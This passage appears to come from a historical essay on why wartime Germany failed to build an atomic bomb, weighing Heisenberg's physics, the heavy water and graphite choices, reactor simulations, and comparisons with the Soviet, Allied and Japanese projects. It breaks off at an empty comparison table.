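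The best evidence that the German scientists had a reactor-bomb in mind is a paper the theorist Paul Müller wrote in May 1940 on using uranium as an explosive. He called for at least 70 per cent more uranium-235 than uranium-238, with water to slow the neutrons, but a bomb that relied on slow neutrons would have fizzled.

Meyer and Schwarz reply that Müller's view was not necessarily Heisenberg's. In December 1939 Heisenberg had written that the explosive had to be almost pure uranium-235, which they take to mean that he was thinking of fast neutrons. But his reason was that even a little uranium-238 would capture neutrons at its resonance, an energy at which it absorbs them very strongly. As Popp and de Klerk point out, this resonance lies far below the energies of the neutrons in a bomb, and matters only when neutrons are slowing down, as they do in a reactor. Heisenberg was right about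 the purity needed, but he was still reasoning as if about a reactor.

By 1945 Heisenberg understood that a bomb needed fast neutrons. He told Hahn that slow ones could never make an explosive, because the material would vaporise at about 5,000 degrees before the reaction was complete. He said this within hours of hearing about Hiroshima, so he is unlikely to have learned it from the news. He also said he had "always" known it, but nobody has established when he first knew.

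Many able physicists first considered a bomb that used slow neutrons. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues in Paris filed a patent for a uranium explosive that included hydrogen compounds to slow the neutrons. The patent also contained some sound ideas, such as keeping the material in separate pieces until detonation. American advisers were still discussing slow-neutron bombs in the spring of 1941. The Allies dropped the idea because a committee had taken up a better one from Frisch and Peierls. Nobody in Germany had to choose between the two, and Army Ordnance's review of February 1942 still drew on Heisenberg's and Müller's early work.

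Walker is right that Goudsmit's charge was unfair to Heisenberg, at least by the end of the war. But the wartime papers contain no proper theory of a bomb, as the critics say. Goudsmit later made the weaker claim that the Germans had "only a very vague notion" of how a bomb works, which is close to the truth.

### Graphite

For decades, the most famous German mistake was Walther Bothe's measurement of graphite. In Heidelberg, Bothe and a colleague tested how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, using the purest graphite they could get from Siemens, an electrical company. It absorbed so many neutrons that a graphite reactor seemed either impossible or bound to be enormous. Army Ordnance chose heavy water. Fermi later built a working reactor with graphite.

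After the war, Heisenberg read the official American account and wrote in the draft of his 1946 article that a mistake by Bothe had held up the whole project. Bothe protested, and Heisenberg accepted a new wording. But the story kept circulating among Heisenberg's colleagues, and Irving's book brought it to a wider audience.

Walker showed in 1990 that Army Ordnance had chosen heavy water more carefully than this. Wilhelm Hanle, the Göttingen physicist who had lectured on uranium piles in April 1939, found that even the Siemens graphite contained boron and cadmium, both strong absorbers of neutrons. Bothe had burned the graphite to ash, and these impurities had escaped, so he blamed the carbon for absorption caused by the boron and cadmium. Hanle reported this to Army Ordnance, which knew when it chose heavy water that pure carbon would work.

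Recent research, which Popp and de Klerk accepted when they changed their minds about heavy water in 2026, goes further in Bothe's favour. He measured his graphite correctly, but his result did not apply to pure carbon. German graphite was made from coal and contained more impurities than American graphite, which was made from oil.

Hanle's work shows that somebody competent in Germany caught the error, so the choice of heavy water over graphite was a matter of money. Army Ordnance thought it would be far too expensive to make large amounts of graphite free of boron and cadmium, and Heisenberg had calculated that a graphite pile would need much more uranium as well as more moderator. The only large heavy water plant in the world was in occupied Norway, and Germany did not pay for deliveries from occupied countries. The army told the plant to raise its output from 20 litres a year to a ton.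 Several German scientists already had experience with heavy water, and a heavy water pile would have been smaller, making it easier to cool and to put underground.

The decision was reasonable for a project with a small budget, but a government that badly wanted a pile would have tried both graphite and heavy water, as the Americans did. They built graphite piles, pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, and set up three heavy water plants in the United States and one in Canada.

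### The piles

From then on, the pace of the German pile work depended on heavy water. The first clear success came in Leipzig in the spring of 1942, with a sphere of alternating layers of uranium metal and heavy water around a neutron source. Döpel and Heisenberg measured about 13 per cent more neutrons coming out through the surface than the source supplied.

| Pile | Date | Moderator | Result |
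|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Spring 1942 | 140 kg of heavy water | 13 per cent more neutrons |
| Fermi's test pile, Chicago | Summer 1942 | 32,000 kg of graphite | Neutrons multiplied |
| Fermi's first reactor, Chicago | December 1942 | Over 350,000 kg of graphite | Self-sustaining |
| First American heavy water reactor | May 1944 | 6,300 kg of heavy water | Self-sustaining |
| Haigerloch | Spring 1945 | 1,400 kg of heavy water | Not self-sustaining |

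The Leipzig experimenters were careless about safety. The pile later blew up in a chemical explosion that, Landsman writes, almost killed Heisenberg.

The arrangement of the uranium mattered as much as the amount. In a pile, a neutron should leave the uranium soon after it is released, slow down in the moderator, and then re-enter the uranium. A cube has moderator on every side, but in a wide flat plate a neutron that moves sideways stays in the uranium while it is still fast, and uranium-238 is more likely to absorb it as it slows down. This is why Diebner's cubes did better than Heisenberg's plates. Walker thinks that Heisenberg's insistence, late in the war, on finishing his series of experiments with plates may have delayed progress towards a self-sustaining reaction.

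Gerlach told Hahn at Farm Hall that when the cubes first gave a much stronger result, he went to Speer's deputy about it, and later told officials that a politician with such an engine could achieve anything he wanted. Heisenberg eventually accepted the cubes, and the Haigerloch pile was made of them. Capable people in the project had caught the error, but it lasted because Heisenberg outranked them and nobody in authority wanted a pile enough to overrule him.

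The Haigerloch pile probably failed in the end for lack of material. A physicist who took his doctorate under Heisenberg in 1955 and then worked for Diebner wrote, in Physics Today's *More on How Nazi Germany Failed to Develop the Atomic Bomb*, that it failed to sustain a reaction "only for the lack of available" heavy water. He remembered a photograph of the pile hanging outside Heisenberg's office, so his view probably came from people who were proud of it. Still, the first American heavy water reactor used four and a half times as much heavy water, though it was built to run continuously and so does not show the minimum needed.

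The Germans were also unprepared for a pile that worked, because theirs lacked control rods, the neutron-absorbing rods that operators pull out slowly to start a pile and push back in to stop it. Heisenberg believed that a pile would steady itself, and he had some basis for this, since a pile usually reacts more weakly as it gets hotter. But a pile that has become too reactive will overheat before this effect can steady it. For most of the war, no German group was close enough to starting a working reactor that it had to think harder about how to stop one.

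### Plutonium on paper

Work on the plutonium route could start without such experiments. In 1939 Niels Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler published a theory of fission that explained why uranium-235 splits easily: its nucleus has an odd number of neutrons, so it gains extra energy when it absorbs one more. Popp and colleagues write that once the American paper on element 94 appeared in June 1940, anybody familiar with the theory could have inferred that the new element would behave like uranium-235, because its nucleus would also have an odd number of neutrons.

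The Germans made some progress. Bernstein and Cassidy credit Hahn with showing in 1941 that element 93, von Weizsäcker's first candidate for a nuclear explosive, was too unstable. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Speer's meeting that a reactor might one day produce an explosive millions of times more powerful than any existing one, and that if the war with America lasted several more years, atomic energy might decide it.

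But the Germans did not follow up with research. They had no plutonium sample because they lacked a cyclotron, but that does not explain why they did no calculations. They could have estimated how much plutonium a pile would make, how to separate it from the fuel, and how much a bomb would need. Houtermans, who worked outside the project, had already made a start.

At Farm Hall the German scientists still seemed unfamiliar with plutonium, element 94. On 6 August Harteck suggested that the Americans might have run a reactor and separated "93", and Gerlach used the same number. Element 93 does turn into 94, so Harteck was on the right track, but the Germans had ruled out 93 itself four years earlier. Wirtz thought it unlikely that the bomb had come from a reactor. The next day Heisenberg suggested that if the Americans had not got as far with the reactor as the Germans had, there was "a possibility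 of making money". The Americans already had three large reactors at Hanford, and on 9 August they dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

The evidence on plutonium strongly suggests a lack of effort. The German scientists knew that plutonium was a possibility and told their government so, but they did not pursue it.

### What changed in a week

Heisenberg worked out the bomb at Farm Hall because, he said, it would be "a disgrace if we, the professors who have worked on it", could not at least find out how the Americans had done it. Pride motivated him, and he had the time. He had no new data on uranium-235 and no help from the physicists Germany had expelled, and he used the same mathematics as in 1939, so he had the ability to solve this problem all along.

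The other prisoners were also quick. On the first evening Wirtz bet that the Americans had separated the isotopes by repeated diffusion, the method used at one big plant at Oak Ridge. Harteck guessed that they had used enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, instruments that separate atoms with a magnet, which was the method used at the other. Heisenberg reckoned that 100,000 spectrographs, each making a milligram a day, would produce about 30 kilograms in a year. None of this was beyond the prisoners during the war, but Wirtz said that the Germans had had "one man working on it".

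After Hiroshima, Heisenberg realised that his first answer for the amount a bomb needed was wrong, because nobody could have dropped 13 tons of uranium-235 from an aeroplane. He had no such check in wartime Germany, and more effort might not have revealed the mistake. A colleague like Peierls, who had known for years how careless Heisenberg was with numbers, might have found it in an afternoon. But during the war Heisenberg had no calculation to correct, so a critic could have helped only if somebody had first tried to work out the answer.

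The critical mass was also the easy part of the problem. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the Germans knew a few general principles but had left all the really hard problems "untackled and unsolved". These included how to bring the pieces of a bomb together fast enough, how to keep it from going off too early, and how to shape and crush plutonium. Heisenberg worked out the critical mass in a week after neglecting it for more than five years, but nobody at Farm Hall had been tested on these harder problems.

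## Could a determined German project have succeeded?

A determined German project would probably not have produced a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany lacked the means to make one from uranium-235. A plutonium bomb was just conceivable, if a large and well-run project had begun by about the middle of 1940 and met no serious setback. If a bomb was out of reach, neither motivation nor talent explains why Germany did not build one, though either may explain why nobody tried.

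Popp and colleagues reached these conclusions in a 2026 feasibility study based on two real programmes. They took costs, workforces and timetables from the Manhattan Project, and used the V-2 rocket programme to judge how much the German state could spend on a single weapon. Both programmes formally began in mid-1942. The Manhattan Project cost about 2 billion dollars, and the V-2 about 2 billion Reichsmarks.

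To change the course of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. The Manhattan Project took three years from its formal start to produce its first four bombs, after roughly three years of research in universities and industry. Popp and colleagues think a well-organised programme could have done that early research much faster. They therefore give their ideal German project four years, starting in June 1940, when German physicists could first read about element 94. By comparison, the Allies took more than five years from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the Trinity test.

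### The uranium bomb

About two thirds of the Manhattan Project's money and workers went into the uranium bomb. At the 1940 exchange rate, Oak Ridge cost one and a half times as much as the V-2 program, though Popp and colleagues put the figure at three times. Spending that much would have given Germany a single weapon.

The other obstacles are less conclusive individually. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge took up to 20,000 people to build and 4,800 to operate its tanks, and the gaseous diffusion plant took almost as many to build. Germany found more workers than that for the V-2, although most were prisoners. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity, equal to about 3 per cent of what Germany generated in 1943. That would have been a serious but not impossible burden on a strained economy.

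Bombing is a stronger objection. The gaseous diffusion plant was one of the largest buildings in the world, and Germany could not have hidden an equivalent plant or easily put it underground.

Time was the worst problem. The Americans needed two and a half years after breaking ground at Oak Ridge to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, even with three kinds of plant working together. Harteck's centrifuge was the most promising German method, and centrifuges are now the cheapest way to enrich uranium. But British, Dutch and German engineers needed decades to perfect them, mainly because they had to develop better materials. Heisenberg's judgement that Germany could not make a uranium bomb during the war was correct.

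### The plutonium bomb

Plutonium was much cheaper. Hanford cost 390 million dollars, about half as much as the V-2, and adding the whole cost of Los Alamos still brings the total to less than 60 per cent of the V-2's. Hanford's workforce averaged 22,500, though DuPont had to hire over 94,000 people to maintain it because so many left. The German state could have found the money and the labourers.

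A determined project would then have had to solve several technical problems, starting with a proper theory of the bomb, which the Germans never worked out. Next, it would have had to make a trace of plutonium and study it. Popp and colleagues think the captured cyclotron in Copenhagen would have been adequate for this. Heisenberg kept that cyclotron out of German hands and Gentner protected the one in Paris, but a government that badly wanted plutonium would have overruled both men.

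The graphite Germany had was not pure enough for a pile. In a calculation translated in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Höcker estimated that neutrons could multiply in a graphite pile only if carbon's capture cross-section, a measure of how readily it absorbs them, was below 7.8 millibarns. *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, a computer reconstruction of the last German pile, gives a figure of 12.2 millibarns for the best graphite that German industry could supply in quantity. American graphite averaged 6.2 even before manufacturers purified it. Unless Germany paid for purer graphite, it had to use heavy water.

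A pile fuelled with natural uranium makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for every megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt pile would therefore make 75 grams a day, or 6 kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, in 80 days. Enough plutonium for three bombs would take 240 days. To have them by June 1944, the pile would have had to reach full power by about October 1943, and earlier still to allow time for the fuel to cool and for chemists to extract the plutonium. The first Hanford pile started almost a year after October 1943.

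Power matters a great deal here, as the same arithmetic shows for piles that the Americans did build.

| Pile | Moderator and uranium | Power | Time to make 6 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-3, the first American heavy-water reactor | 6.3 tonnes of heavy water, 2.6 tonnes of uranium | 0.3 megawatts | About 73 years |
| X-10, the test pile at Oak Ridge | Over 600 tonnes of graphite, 100 tonnes of uranium | Up to 4 megawatts | At least 5½ years |
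| Imagined German pile | Heavy water | 100 megawatts | 80 days |
| One Hanford pile | Graphite | 250 megawatts | 32 days |

The Uranium Club spent the war trying to build a pile that merely sustained a chain reaction. Such a pile would have been useless for making bombs, except as a first step towards a reactor several hundred times as powerful.

Uranium was the easier of the two materials to get. Popp and colleagues put German production of uranium metal during the war at about 13.7 tonnes, while Park and colleagues count 5.5 tonnes for the pile experiments. Either amount is small, but Germany did not lack ore. The Belgian oxide it seized contained more than 300 tonnes of uranium, and a determined government could have built more factories to turn it into metal.

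Heavy water was harder to obtain. At its best rate of 180 kilograms a month, the Norwegian plant would have needed almost three years to fill a pile like CP-3, and a 100-megawatt pile would surely have needed more heavy water. New plants would also have taken a long time to reach full output. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), a converted fertiliser works at Trail in British Columbia delivered its first heavy water in June 1943, at 16 kilograms a month. It reached its full rate of about 450 kilograms a month only in December 1944, even though it was not being bombed.

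A powerful pile would also have run into unexpected problems. The first one at Hanford stopped soon after it started because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The operators solved this by loading more uranium, which would have been difficult in Germany if the designers had planned the pile around scarce materials.

The next step after the pile was reprocessing, which meant extracting the plutonium from the intensely radioactive used fuel. American chemists did this by remote control behind thick concrete walls and leaded glass, with filters for the exhaust gases and underground tanks for the liquid waste. A bomb hitting a German plant of this kind would have contaminated the whole region, so the Germans would probably have had to build the plant in a rock cavern. Groves feared they might speed up production by using forced labour and ignoring safety,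 and Popp and colleagues think they probably would have.

Plutonium is hard to shape because it has six crystal structures between room temperature and its melting point, and it can crumble into a powder that catches fire. The metallurgists at Los Alamos had to discover that adding gallium makes it stable enough to shape. Implosion is the one step where Germany may have had an advantage. After the navy asked for mines that could sink a ship from 40 metres below, the army did advanced work on shaped charges, which are explosives formed to concentrate their force in one direction. But a plutonium bomb also needs all its detonators to fire within about a microsecond of one another, and Popp and colleagues consider this the hardest problem that Los Alamos solved.

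They conclude that a few plutonium bombs by 1944 were "not totally impossible but very unlikely". This seems right, if slightly generous, because their timetable allows for no major delay and the Americans had several. The Americans were also making uranium-235 in case plutonium failed, whereas a German project would have had to rely entirely on an element that nobody in Germany had ever seen. The estimate also leaves out delivery. The Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tonnes and the V-2 could carry about one, so Germany would have needed a heavy bomber that could get through Allied air defences.

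### Sabotage and bombing

The Allies attacked the heavy water supply. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that made heavy water at the Norsk Hydro plant near Rjukan. The Germans repaired it, and American bombers attacked the plant in November. When the Germans tried to take the remaining stock to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing Norwegian passengers. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that Esau called the destruction of heavy water plants the "Norwegian National Sport". Norsk Hydro suffered 16 million kroner of damage.

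Park and colleagues put Germany's total wartime supply of heavy water at 2,840 kilograms. If the plant had kept up its best rate for the two years after the commando raid, it would have made about 4,300 kilograms, and Germany could have had enough by early 1945 for a pile like CP-3. The attacks may therefore have prevented a working German reactor, but they did not prevent a bomb, because Germany had nothing else in place to make one.

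Air raids also slowed the work inside Germany. The company building Harteck's centrifuge lost time to raids and material shortages, and in September 1944 bombers badly damaged the Frankfurt works that made the uranium metal. Popp and colleagues think heavy water plants next to German power stations were feasible, but these would also have been exposed to air raids.

A larger project would have drawn heavier attacks. The construction camp at Hanford in the United States housed 45,000 people by July 1944, and a German equivalent would have been easy to notice. The Allies bombed a Norwegian fertiliser plant because of a German project with fewer than 100 staff, and they would have gone to much greater lengths to destroy a larger one. We therefore can't assume that the Allies would have responded to a greater German effort as they did to the actual one.

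### Would pooling the uranium cubes have helped?

*Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) makes the most publicised recent claim about the project, that the Germans could have had a working reactor if they had shared their uranium. While tracing the 664 cubes from the Haigerloch pile, Koeth found papers in the American National Archives about roughly 400 more cubes of the same size, which had belonged to Diebner's group. An earlier computer model suggested that the Haigerloch pile might have worked with 50 per cent more cubes. Koeth and Hiebert concluded that the combined stock would have been "more than enough", and blamed the rivalry between the groups.

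Later simulations do not support this claim, which would make Germany's lack of a working reactor a failure of organisation. They calculate the pile's multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction sustains itself when k reaches 1. Park (2022), in *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor*, found a k of 0.958 for the pile as Heisenberg's group built it. Adding 470 of Diebner's cubes to the same tank in the simulation lowered k to 0.951.

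Adding fuel made the pile worse because the extra cubes displaced heavy water, and there was already too little of it between the cubes. Park and colleagues calculated that neutrons need to travel almost 20 centimetres through heavy water to slow down fully, but the average gap between the cubes was less than 9 centimetres. The best arrangement they found using all the cubes and the 1,500 litres of heavy water on hand had a multiplication factor of only 0.968. Reaching 1, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, would have taken about 1,000 more litres.

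Later studies are even less favourable to the claim. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, found that the pile had more uranium than it needed. In a wider tank, with about 3,170 litres of perfectly pure heavy water, 430 cubes would have been enough to bring it to the verge of a chain reaction. Heisenberg's group had about 1,360 litres. Park and colleagues, who include Koeth and Hiebert, used a purity of 96.8 per cent, which American chemists measured in samples of the Haigerloch heavy water in 1947. They calculated a k of 0.938 and found that the pile would have needed 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres. Germany made enough metal for 2,374 cubes during the war, but had only 2,643 litres of heavy water of that purity, so the pile would not have worked even if every group had given up all its material.

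The shortfall was about 750 litres of heavy water, less than five months of Norwegian production at its best rate. This supports the view that sabotage did more than rivalry to prevent a German reactor. It also counts against Heisenberg's 1947 statement that a "relatively small amount of uranium" would in all probability have been enough, and against Wirtz's belief that one big experiment would have succeeded.

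The reactor design was good by the end. Wiesenmüller and colleagues varied the spacing of the cubes while keeping the amount of heavy water fixed, and found that Heisenberg's group had chosen almost exactly the best distance. Better physics could have improved the reactor very little with the materials in that cellar. Enriching the uranium from 0.7 to 1 per cent uranium-235 would have been enough to make it critical, but even the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge reached only 0.86 per cent.

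Even if the Haigerloch pile had gone critical, it would have done so in the last weeks of the war, with too little power to make a useful amount of plutonium.

### The rocket Germany did build

The V-2 is the best evidence of what the German state would do for a weapon its leaders believed in. It spent some 200 times as much on the rocket as on the uranium project. A fairly small group of engineers developed the V-2, but some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the programme, which produced more than 600 rockets a month. About 20,000 of these workers died because of the inhumane conditions at the Mittelbau-Dora camp.

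Germany's leaders were therefore ruthless and willing to gamble. They paid an enormous price for the V-2, a rocket that often missed its target and carried about a tonne of ordinary explosive. If they had believed in an atomic bomb as strongly, they would probably have paid for an equivalent of Hanford too. Their lack of motivation was specific to the bomb and came from what they had heard about when it could be ready.

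HistoryNet compares Heisenberg with Wernher von Braun, the engineer who persuaded the regime to commit large resources to ballistic missiles despite its competing bureaucracies. Von Braun's example shows that a determined scientist could win over the Nazi leadership. But he had an easier case to make, because his engineers were gradually improving a technology that already worked. When the heat of re-entry kept making V-2s explode in the air, the engineers packed glass wool between the explosive and the outer wall, and about 70 per cent then exploded on the ground. Heisenberg had no working pile to show, and could not have had one in 1942.

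Failure would also have set back a bomb project more than it did the rocket project. A rocket that blew up in the air was one of hundreds that month. An atomic bomb that went off too early would have wasted 80 days of a large reactor's output, and each test to fix the problem would have used up more plutonium. Prisoners could not have solved that problem. They could have dug caverns and handled radioactive waste, which would have killed many of them, but a bomb also required thousands of trained specialists, many of whom Germany would have had to take from its work on rockets, aircraft and submarines.

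### Powers's timetable

Powers thought that Germany could have moved much faster. In a passage that HistoryNet quotes from *Heisenberg's War*, he wrote that if a serious effort had begun in mid-1940, a bomb "might have been tested in 1943". His claim that Heisenberg killed the German bomb depends on a timetable like this, because it assumes that Germany could otherwise have built one. HistoryNet adds that few people who have studied the German programme closely agree with him.

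Powers and the 2026 study start from the same date, but Powers allows about a year less. The heavy water supply alone rules out his schedule for a pile like CP-3. Even if the Norwegian plant had made 180 kilograms a month from the first day, it would have taken until mid-1943 to supply the 6.3 tonnes, and in 1940 it was making about 10 kilograms a month. The pile would then have had to run for months at a power that no German group had begun to design for. A graphite pile would not have needed heavy water, but the Americans, with far more money and no air raids, did not start their first powerful one until September 1944.

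The starting date is also a problem for the motivation explanation. In the summer of 1940 Germany had just defeated France, and its leaders saw no need for a new weapon. No other country had begun a large bomb project, so Germany would have needed more foresight than either of its enemies to start one then.

If German leaders had shared Roosevelt's urgency and approved full-scale plants when he did, in December 1942, they would still have started about two and a half years too late, even with equally good physicists. The army's decision in the winter of 1941–42 not to expand the project was therefore reasonable even for a government that wanted the bomb. The fourth premise of the motivation explanation is that Germany could have got much further if it had tried as hard as the Allies. This is true of the reactor and the theory of the bomb, but probably false of the bomb itself.

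## What do the British, French, Soviet and Japanese projects show?

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan also had capable physicists working on fission, and their governments supported that work to very different degrees. Comparing them with Germany and the United States tests motivation and talent better than comparing those two alone. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the wartime bomb "something of a natural experiment", because five major powers attempted it: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. France, which Germany defeated in June 1940, makes a sixth case.

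### France and Britain

In early 1939 France was ahead of everyone in work on the chain reaction. Szilard had begged Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to keep its neutron measurements secret, but the team published them in *Nature*. In May their colleague Francis Perrin published the first estimate of a critical mass, which Ord gives as 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a reflector. Ord describes this as a figure for uranium-235, but Perrin was calculating for ordinary uranium, which is why Peierls could get a completely different answer a year later.

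The French team also had a powerful patron in Raoul Dautry, the armaments minister, who helped it obtain almost all of the world's heavy water from Norway early in 1940. As the German army approached Paris, two of the team's physicists, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, took the heavy water to England. France did not test a bomb until 1960. Its wartime project ended too early to show what more effort could have achieved. However, the team's 1939 patent for a uranium explosive relied on slow neutrons, so even the leaders in chain-reaction research did not yet understand how a bomb would work.

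Britain got much further. After the MAUD report, Churchill decided in the late summer of 1941 that Britain would build the bomb, so it had able scientists, urgency and government approval. But the MAUD committee had badly underestimated the cost. It estimated $20 million for a separation plant, and Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. Britain had no industry to spare for a project on that scale. The US Department of Energy (2010) writes that the British reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

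The underestimate probably helped the Allies. If the committee had known the real cost, it might have concluded, as the German army did, that a bomb was not practical during the war. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the Americans would have finished in time without the British. Groves gave conflicting opinions. He called British help "helpful but not vital" but also wrote that without British interest "there probably would have been no atomic bomb to drop on Hiroshima".

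### The Soviet Union before Hiroshima

According to Holloway (2004) in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Soviet nuclear physics was already strong in the 1930s. In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Two Leningrad colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, worked out the conditions for a chain reaction.

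In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would have a critical mass of about 10 kilograms, close to the MAUD committee's figure. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that they relied on Peierls's published paper about critical size and stressed its importance to them. The two physicists had no émigrés to help them and no order to design a weapon, so the calculation required interest in the question more than exceptional talent.

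The Soviet physicists made mistakes too, though Ord's account of one is too sweeping. Ord writes that they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and so believed that a pile needed enriched uranium until spies told them otherwise in 1943. But Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, quote an account of a 1940 conference at which Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, listed ordinary uranium with heavy water as one of two possible routes.

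Soviet scientists tried to interest their government in nuclear research before the war reached them. Kurchatov, Khariton and Flerov sent the Academy of Sciences a research plan in August 1940. In February 1941 the physicist V.A. Maslov wrote to the defence commissar about the need to organise military work on atomic energy (Maslov (1941), *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Germany invaded in June, and nuclear research stopped. Kurchatov went to the Black Sea to protect warships from magnetic mines, and Flerov trained as an engineer for bombers.

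According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov got permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where he argued for restarting nuclear research. In 1942 he sent Kurchatov pages of calculations on a fast-neutron chain reaction and a sketch of a gun-type bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin, asking for a meeting on nuclear research and warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Nobody knows whether Stalin read the letter.

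Stalin's government already had better information than Flerov. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who was private secretary to a British minister, had passed on the MAUD committee's findings in the autumn of 1941, but the Soviets did nothing with them. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this was because the German army was advancing on Moscow, so a bomb that would take three years was of little use, and because Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

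Stalin signed an order on 28 September 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. By Holloway's account, other intelligence about German work prompted the order, and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted it. Flerov's letter may have helped but was probably not what persuaded Stalin. The order required the Academy only to resume research and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Kurchatov, whom the Soviet government chose to lead its atomic project, doubted that the work could help to win the war. He started with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 rubles, and his laboratory had 100 people in 1944, including support staff. On 29 September 1944, after reading 3,000 pages of new intelligence about the enormous effort abroad, he wrote to Beria that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took charge that December and the work sped up, but in May 1945 he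 and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for the following year.

Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and he thinks the German one was roughly the same size. He counts everyone involved in the German work, unlike Popp and de Klerk, who arrive at under 100. Soviet spies had reported that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July. Yet by Holloway's account, as summarised in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, felt no urgency. The country had been fighting for its survival since 1941, and that had made a weapon that was still years away less attractive, as it had for the German army.

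### The Soviet Union after Hiroshima

Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to run the project. "Ask for whatever you like," he told Kurchatov. "You won't be refused." The Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the war, and much of its industry was in ruins, but officials began to call the bomb "Problem Number One". Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 people working on the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 prospected and mined at home. More than 200,000 built plants, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and factories.

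Kurchatov had hoped to finish in 1947, but the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. It used a plutonium bomb that he and Khariton had based on the American design because they were under pressure to be quick. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that espionage saved about a year and Ord estimates one to two years, while Carnegie Quarterly reports that without it the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

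The Soviet physicists were largely the same people before and after August 1945. Chernyshev (2025), a physicist at the Russian nuclear weapons centre, counts only about 140 working on nuclear physics at the end of that year. So a shortage of ability had not kept the project small. The government's commitment grew then because Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

But other things also changed around the time of Hiroshima. The end of the war freed people and factories, and the Red Army controlled new sources of uranium. The American bomb had proved that a bomb was possible, so Stalin was no longer gambling on an uncertain idea.

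Chernyshev argues that an earlier decision would have done little to bring the Soviet bomb forward, because the country had no uranium. He is partly right. Most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, and Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year on the first reactor. But Holloway notes that before August 1945 the Soviet government had hardly looked for uranium at home. The shortage was therefore partly a result of the project's low priority, just as Germany's lack of heavy water was.

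The Soviet case also weakens Goudsmit's claim that science under dictatorship could not match science in a democracy. Beria posted a representative at every nuclear plant, and informers sent in denunciations of Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory. Scientists later told a story, probably untrue, that Beria had drawn up a list of who would be shot if the first test failed. The test succeeded, though the scientists had the American design to copy.

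### Japan

In Japan, the armed forces approached the physicists. A general asked Yoshio Nishina, a leading nuclear physicist in Tokyo, to study fission in 1940, and the army authorised a bomb project in April 1941. Nishina had worked with Lawrence's help on a large cyclotron, a machine that Germany lacked. According to the Nuclear Museum, his team first concluded that a bomb was theoretically possible but not technically feasible. It kept trying to separate uranium-235 by thermal diffusion. Some historians suspect that Nishina wanted military money for his cyclotrons.

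The officers understood little of the project they were funding. When the general in charge heard that a bomb needed 10 kilograms of uranium, he asked why they should not use 10 kilograms of ordinary explosive instead. Nishina replied, "That's nonsense," according to the Nuclear Museum.

The Japanese navy set up a committee of physicists under Nishina, which reached a negative verdict and broke up after several meetings. Strong objections from another physicist, Hantaro Nagaoka, seem to have influenced the verdict, according to minutes described in KAKEN's *Comparative History of Early Nuclear Projects in Japan, Germany, and Russia*, a summary of research led by the historian Masakatsu Yamazaki. The navy still approached Bunsaku Arakatsu in Kyoto in 1942. He doubted that a bomb would be ready in time, and the navy answered that it could use one in the next war.

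Ord says the Japanese effort quickly grew to about 100 researchers. Reliable information on its funding is scarce. *Go Navy Project*, an unsourced post on an internet forum, says the navy gave Arakatsu's group 600,000 yen in March 1943, which would be about $140,000 at the pre-war exchange rate. If that is roughly right, the grant was tiny compared with what a separation plant would have cost.

The results were equally small. doc.surf's *Japanese nuclear weapons program* lists small quantities of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used to separate uranium isotopes, and a failed attempt to enrich it. An air raid destroyed the thermal diffusion apparatus in April 1945. *The Kuroda Papers* (Rider, 2020) examines the surviving papers of the Tokyo project, which contain drawings of the gas process and the separation column but no bomb design. Arakatsu's group was still working on a centrifuge when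 the war ended. Although Japan's position became more desperate every year from 1942, its bomb projects never got beyond laboratory work.

### Comparing the cases

| Project | Ability | Urgency | Resources | Knowledge of rivals | Access to leaders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
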